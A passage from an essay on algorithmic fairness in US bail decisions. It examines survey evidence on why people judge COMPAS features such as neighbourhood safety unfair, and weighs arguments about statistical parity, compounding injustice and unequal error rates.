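| Hiring | Title VII | Applicants and employees, after filing a charge | Statute in force; withdrawal of the Uniform Guidelines planned |
| Renting, buying and mortgages | Fair Housing Act | People affected | Statute in force; HUD's proposals apparently not final |
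| Car loans, credit cards and other credit | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Borrowers, if a court rejects the CFPB's reading | Effects test removed in July 2026; two lawsuits filed |
| Home insurance | Fair Housing Act | Customers, unless state law blocks the claim | Statute in force |
| Other insurance | State insurance law | Mostly state regulators | Varies; Colorado limits unexplained disparities |
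| Automated hiring in Illinois, California and New Jersey | State civil rights law | Workers and state agencies | In force |
| High-risk AI in Colorado | AI Act of 2024 | Attorney general | Postponed in 2025 pending a rewrite |
| AI in Texas | AI law in force since January 2026 | Nobody, without proof of intent | In force |

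## Whether causing a disparity is what makes a feature unfair

Most defendants have no legal claim over the racial effects of the neighbourhood safety item, but a court can treat people unfairly without breaking the law. Many Americans think it would be unfair to use the item in bail decisions, though their reasons seem to concern the answer's relevance more than its effect on racial groups.

### What people object to

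In September and October 2017, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues surveyed 576 people in the United States: 196 experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and 380 people recruited through a survey firm that matched its sample to the census. Respondents read that judges in Broward County were using a computer program to help decide which defendants to release on bail, and that the program considered a certain feature. They saw one COMPAS question as an example of the feature, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that using the feature was fair. Each respondent judged ten features. The table gives the Mechanical Turk results, with ratings of 1 to 3 counted as unfair and 5 to 7 as fair.

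| Feature | Unfair | Fair |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 3% | 95% |
| Defendant's own criminal history | 3% | 94% |
| Substance abuse | 24% | 68% |
| Stability of job and housing | 29% | 62% |
| Personality | 44% | 46% |
| Criminal attitudes | 51% | 40% |
| Neighbourhood safety | 64% | 30% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 67% | 26% |
| Social life and free time | 70% | 23% |
| Education and behaviour at school | 71% | 21% |

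Respondents in the census-matched sample ranked the features similarly, but they agreed less about each one and were more likely to call a feature fair. Only about one in nine respondents was black, so the results mostly reflect the views of people whom a disparity against black defendants would not harm.

Respondents also rated each feature on eight properties. The researchers then used logistic regression to estimate how each rating changes the odds that someone calls a feature fair if the other seven stay the same.

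| Property | Statement that respondents rated | Odds ratio per point |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The information is relevant to this decision | 2.47 |
| Causes outcome | The feature can cause someone to breach bail | 1.29 |
| Reliability | Someone can assess the information reliably | 1.27 |
| Volitionality | A person can change the feature by choice | 1.18 |
| Caused by group membership | Belonging to a protected group can cause the feature | 1.03 |
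| Privacy | The information is private | 0.95 |
| Causes disparity | Using the feature can harm protected groups | 0.95 |
| Vicious cycle | Using the feature can cause a vicious cycle | 0.84 |

If someone is equally likely to call a feature fair or unfair, one more point of agreement that the feature is relevant raises the probability that they call it fair from 50% to 71%. One more point of agreement that it harms protected groups lowers that probability from 50% to 49%, which is not a statistically significant change (p = 0.159). How strongly they agree that group membership causes the feature also has no significant effect.

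This is weaker evidence of indifference to disparities than it looks. An odds ratio of 0.95 per point reduces the odds by about a quarter from one end of the scale to the other, and the margin of error includes anything from a halving to a slight increase. Privacy has the same odds ratio and counts as significant only because its p-value is 0.049.

The model also pools all ten features, so it estimates a single average effect and would not show whether disparity matters a great deal to people's views on neighbourhood safety but not at all to their views on personality. Controlling for the other properties may also hide some of the effect. Suppose a respondent decides that the neighbourhood question mostly picks out black defendants, and therefore rates it as irrelevant and likely to cause a vicious cycle. In the model, the objection would count as an effect of relevance and the cycle, although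 it began with disparity. When the researchers asked people in a pilot survey to choose their reasons from a list, relevance came up in 74% of responses, but at least 15% of respondents used each of the other properties, including disparity.

The survey counts against the claim that people who call a feature unfair generally mean that it causes a disparity. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that unfairness covers much more than discrimination. But one step in their argument, that anti-discrimination law does not restrict any of the ten features because none directly records race or sex, fails because they overlook the doctrine of disparate impact, which they cite themselves.

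Respondents disagreed widely about which features cause disparities. On a scale from 0, when answers spread evenly over all the options, to 1, when everyone gives the same answer, agreement about disparity was below 0.2 for every feature. Yet a single model could predict 88% of the Mechanical Turk workers' fairness judgments from their ratings of the eight properties. The researchers infer that people reason in much the same way from different beliefs about the facts, and hope that better data could reduce the disagreement. That is possible, but people who dislike a question may also rate it as irrelevant and unreliable because they dislike it, and better data would then change few fairness judgments.

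In *The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains* (2021), Albach and James Wright extended the survey to 2,157 Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker judged features used in one of six fields: bail, child protection, hospital care, insurance, loans or unemployment aid. The properties carried similar weight in every field, and a model trained on answers from one field predicted judgments in the others with about 80% accuracy. In most cases relevance alone predicted the judgments better than the other seven properties combined.

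That might only show that "relevant to this decision" and "fair to use" mean nearly the same thing to respondents. But Albach also replaced relevance with a more specific property, whether the feature makes the decision more accurate, and got the same result, with some exceptions. The neighbourhood safety item may therefore be unpopular because people doubt that it predicts anything. Jabri found that data on a defendant's census tract barely improve predictions of rearrest, which gives that doubt some support.

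Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2020), in *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, asked 329 Americans about eight features from the Broward County records, which did not include neighbourhood safety. People on the left and right ranked the features in the same order, but those on the left considered all of them less fair. The researchers also state, citing their own earlier work, that people consider features that increase disparity less fair. The 2017 regression does not establish that, but the claim may rest on their other 2018 study, which asked people about disparity directly.

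### Choice, surroundings, cycles and causes

If segregation ended and black and white defendants answered yes to the neighbourhood safety item at the same rate, the item would no longer widen a racial gap, but some people would still object to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* separates comparative complaints, which concern how one person fares relative to others, from non-comparative ones. Several objections to the item are at least partly non-comparative. A good way to test them is to ask whether they also apply to the use of criminal history, which 94% of the Mechanical Turk workers accepted.

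One objection, based on luck egalitarianism, is that people do not freely choose where they live. Luck egalitarians hold that people should bear the consequences of their choices but not of circumstances they did not choose. On this view, a defendant who grew up in a dangerous area and cannot afford to leave has a strong complaint. The complaint against using criminal history is weaker, since people usually choose to commit their crimes, even if they do not choose how closely the police watch them. The survey did not quite test this idea, because it asked whether a person can change the feature, not whether they chose it. A defendant may be able to move but can never undo a conviction, so by that wording criminal history is the less voluntary of the two.

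The principle also excludes too much. It would rule out age, which nobody chooses and which the COMPAS violence scale uses. Pretrial detention is supposed to prevent harm, not punish a choice. Health officials may likewise quarantine a person who caught a disease through no fault of their own. Lack of choice is a reason to make the restriction as mild as possible, and perhaps to compensate the person, but it does not show that the authorities should ignore the risk.

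Another objection is that the item judges individuals by their surroundings. If two men have identical records and one lives on a dangerous street, he gets extra points because of what his neighbours have done. The objection must be that evidence against a person should come from that person's own conduct. It can't just be that the item relies on a statistical generalisation, because criminal history does too. A man with four arrests gets a high score because other men with four arrests were often arrested again. The principle about conduct is coherent, and would also rule out using friends' arrests, but it does not match what respondents thought. More people called school grades and behaviour unfair than called neighbourhood safety unfair, even though grades and behaviour are a person's own doing.

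The item might also feed a cycle of detention and poverty. A defendant who spends weeks in jail may lose a job, fall behind on rent and move to a cheaper area with more crime, which then counts against them at the next arrest. The item cannot start this sequence, because anyone detained because of it already lived in a high-crime area, but it can make such areas harder to leave. Criminal history can drive a stronger cycle. If detention makes people more likely to reoffend, as some research suggests, each new arrest adds to a count that never falls, while the neighbourhood answer can only be yes or no. Anyone who rejects the item for this reason should object at least as strongly to the use of prior arrests.

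The objection closest to disparity is that the item lies on a causal path from race. Because of segregation, a person's race affects where they live, which affects their answer, which may affect whether they go free. Some computer scientists have built fairness tests based on diagrams of such paths. But prior arrests also lie on a path from race, through housing and policing. Anyone using this approach to accept one feature and reject the other has to decide which paths are unfair, and that can't be read off the diagram. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues point out that people would also find it hard to agree on the diagram itself, because their respondents disagreed most about questions of cause.

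### Parity as a moral standard

Even if most people judge a feature unfair for other reasons, the disparity it causes could still be what makes it unfair. The simplest version of this claim is that fairness requires statistical parity, so any feature that moves a court away from parity is unfair.

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, showed that a decision-maker can satisfy parity while treating a group badly. In one of their examples, the decision-maker selects unqualified members of a group so that their failures will seem to justify discriminating against the group later. A bail court could do something similar. Suppose 20 of 100 defendants in each group would reoffend, and the court detains 20 from each. In group A, it assesses everyone carefully and detains the 20 who would reoffend. In group B, it picks 20 at random, so on average it detains 16 people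 who would not reoffend and releases 16 who would. The release rate is 80% in both groups, but the court's records will show reoffending only among the people released from group B.

Dwork and colleagues proposed instead that decision-makers treat similar people similarly. For any two people x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where M(x) is the set of chances that x has of each decision, D measures how much two people's chances differ, and d measures how much the two people differ in ways that matter to the decision. The careless court violates this condition, because a harmless person in group B has a one in five chance of detention and a harmless person in group A has none. But somebody has to supply d. Whether two men with identical records count as different because one lives on a dangerous street is the original dispute about the neighbourhood safety item, and the formula leaves it open.

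The example shows that parity is not enough for fairness. A defender of parity can accept this and say that fairness also requires equal care in assessing people. Hedden (2021) argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that fairness does not require parity at all.

Hedden imagines giving people coins with different biases and assigning the people at random to two rooms. Each coin is labelled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads.

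| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Predictions of heads that are correct | 75% | 60% |
| All predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |

The algorithm ignores the rooms, uses the only relevant fact and predicts better than any alternative. It seems perfectly fair, yet it violates parity, equal error rates and every other statistical condition that Hedden considers except calibration. If a fair procedure can violate a condition, that condition isn't necessary for fairness. Hedden also concludes that violating parity isn't even a small unfairness that other considerations outweigh, because nothing about the case seems even slightly unfair.

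This refutes the view that unequal rates are unfair in themselves, whatever the groups, but not the view that they are unfair between groups with a history like that of black and white Americans. As Hedden acknowledges, nobody has oppressed the people in either room, and a person's room does not affect their coin. Race does affect where people live and how often the police arrest them. Hedden extends the argument to real people whose circumstances are unjust, but again assigns them to rooms at random, so the injustice is still unrelated to the groups being compared. The coin's label is also plainly the right thing to look at and gives no information about the room, whereas the neighbourhood safety item is a weak predictor and a proxy for race.

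A reply to Hedden, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, accepts that the statistical conditions are not necessary for every automated system. It argues that his reasoning does not apply to most systems in use today, and that some of the conditions may be necessary for those systems.

Hedden's claim is also limited to predictions. A fair prediction can contribute to an unjust result, and Hedden suggests fixing the problem elsewhere where possible, for example with reparations, criminal justice reform or different risk thresholds for different groups. Similarly, a city can keep a congestion charge and protect poor drivers by cutting their income tax. Hedden grants that such remedies may be politically impossible and that there is then sometimes good reason to change the algorithm. For an American court, different thresholds are the easiest correction to challenge legally, so dropping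 a feature may be more practical even for someone who agrees with Hedden about fairness.

### Compounding past injustice

A better reason to care about the racial gap is that it did not arise by chance. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2020), the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that people have a moral reason not to compound earlier injustices. She defines compounding an injustice as taking it, or its direct effects, as a reason for an action that makes the victim worse off. In her main example, a life insurer charges a woman more because her partner has abused her. The higher price may accurately reflect her risk, since victims of abuse are more likely to die in the coming year, but it adds a financial loss to the harm she has already suffered.

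The neighbourhood safety item fits this pattern. If a black defendant lives in a high-crime area partly because white residents kept earlier generations of black families out of safer ones, a court that counts his answer against him uses the effect of one injustice as grounds for a further burden. Hellman distinguishes injustices that make data inaccurate, such as biased policing, from those that make people's lives worse in ways that accurate data record. Better data would remove only the inaccuracy, so her objection to the item would still apply even if neighbourhood crime predicted real offences accurately.

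The principle gives a reason against an action, but other reasons can outweigh it. Hellman says that a person may leave an abusive partner even if the partner's behaviour probably stems from abuse he suffered himself. She compares this balancing of reasons with the business necessity defence in disparate-impact law. *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2017) traces the idea to a 1969 appeals court decision against a seniority system that kept black workers out of better-paid jobs.

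This explains better than the four objections above why someone might reject the item but accept criminal history. Using either can compound injustice, but prior arrests predict new arrests much better than the item does. A court loses little predictive accuracy by dropping the item, so even a modest moral reason can be enough to justify dropping it. The explanation is weaker if arrest records mainly reflect policing rather than offending.

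One difficulty is that the item also counts against a white defendant who lives on the same street. If he lives there because of bad luck rather than injustice, Hellman's principle does not cover him. She discusses a similar case, in which a parole board counts the imprisonment of Brett's father and brother against him. She allows that there may also be a reason not to compound misfortune, but does not argue for it. Such a reason would apply to everyone in a high-crime area, whatever their race, and the complaint would no longer depend on the racial gap.

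Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, doubts that compounding injustice is a distinct wrong. Suppose a state refuses early release to prisoners whose personality test shows a tendency to violence, and one prisoner has that tendency because of childhood abuse. The test would be just as useful in a world without child abuse, so Eidelson thinks the state is not exploiting the abuse, and owes this prisoner what it owes anyone as dangerous, as badly off and as responsible for their situation. The same reasoning applies to criminal history, which would also predict reoffending in a just society, and probably to neighbourhood crime. Hellman replied that using the effects of an injustice is wrong in itself, and that she and Eidelson may have different intuitions.

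Eidelson has a different reason to care about disparities. When a society's disadvantages follow racial lines, the pattern itself does damage. Employers and police officers use race as a cue, and people who expect this have less reason to invest in skills. Because black Americans often live near one another and share social networks, one person's setback also harms others. Decisions that track risk accurately tend to extend the pattern, since disadvantaged people have worse prospects on average. The objection applies however the pattern arose, even if the court has not wronged any individual defendant.

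Of these arguments, Eidelson's comes closest to saying that causing a disparity makes a feature objectionable. But it does not support parity as a rule, because the aim is to weaken the pattern, and equal rates do not always do that. Eidelson gives the example of a bank that relaxes its lending criteria to reach more black borrowers, many of whom then lose their homes. Similarly, if a court released more people from a high-crime area and some of them robbed their neighbours, the area might end up worse off. The effect of a disparity also depends on what the decision does to people. If the neighbourhood safety item only leads probation officers to offer more black defendants help with housing, the racial gap in that help may reduce inequality.

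### Who bears the errors

A disparity can also be unfair because the people wrongly detained come mostly from one group. In the invented court, the neighbourhood safety item adds 5 detentions in group A and 15 in group B. If 40% of these additional detainees in each group would have reoffended, the item leads the court to jail 3 people from group A and 9 from group B who would not have. Those 12 people lose their freedom for whatever safety the item provides, and three-quarters of them come from group B.

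A principle from Loi, Herlitz and Heidari helps to assess this complaint. They argue that a decision rule is unfair if people who are equal in the respects that justify unequal outcomes have different statistical prospects depending on their race or other socially salient traits. If detention is justified by the fact that someone would actually reoffend, then everyone who would not reoffend should face the same chance of detention, so false positive rates should be equal. If it is justified by the risk shown by the evidence at the time, then everyone should face the same risk threshold, and false positive rates may differ. Neither reading requires statistical parity, which here would mean detaining each group at the same rate. A judge has only the evidence of risk, which favours the second reading, but a jailed defendant who would not reoffend may reasonably ask why people like him are detained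 more often if they are black.

Hedden's coins show that unequal error rates need not be unfair, since room B has the higher false positive rate only because its coins are harder to predict. Eidelson adds that any imperfect prediction will more often be too pessimistic about members of a disadvantaged group, because even those who do well more often have characteristics associated with bad outcomes. These replies are strongest where no better prediction is available. Hedden stipulates that nothing could outperform the labels on the coins, but a county can usually find another tool that predicts about as well and distributes its mistakes differently. If it can, the extra errors in group B result from its choice of questions. Removing criminal history would also spare some harmless people, but the court would miss many more of the defendants whom the police later arrest. If the neighbourhood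 safety item predicts no better than Jabri's tract data, the court has almost nothing to justify the item's effect on the nine people in group B.
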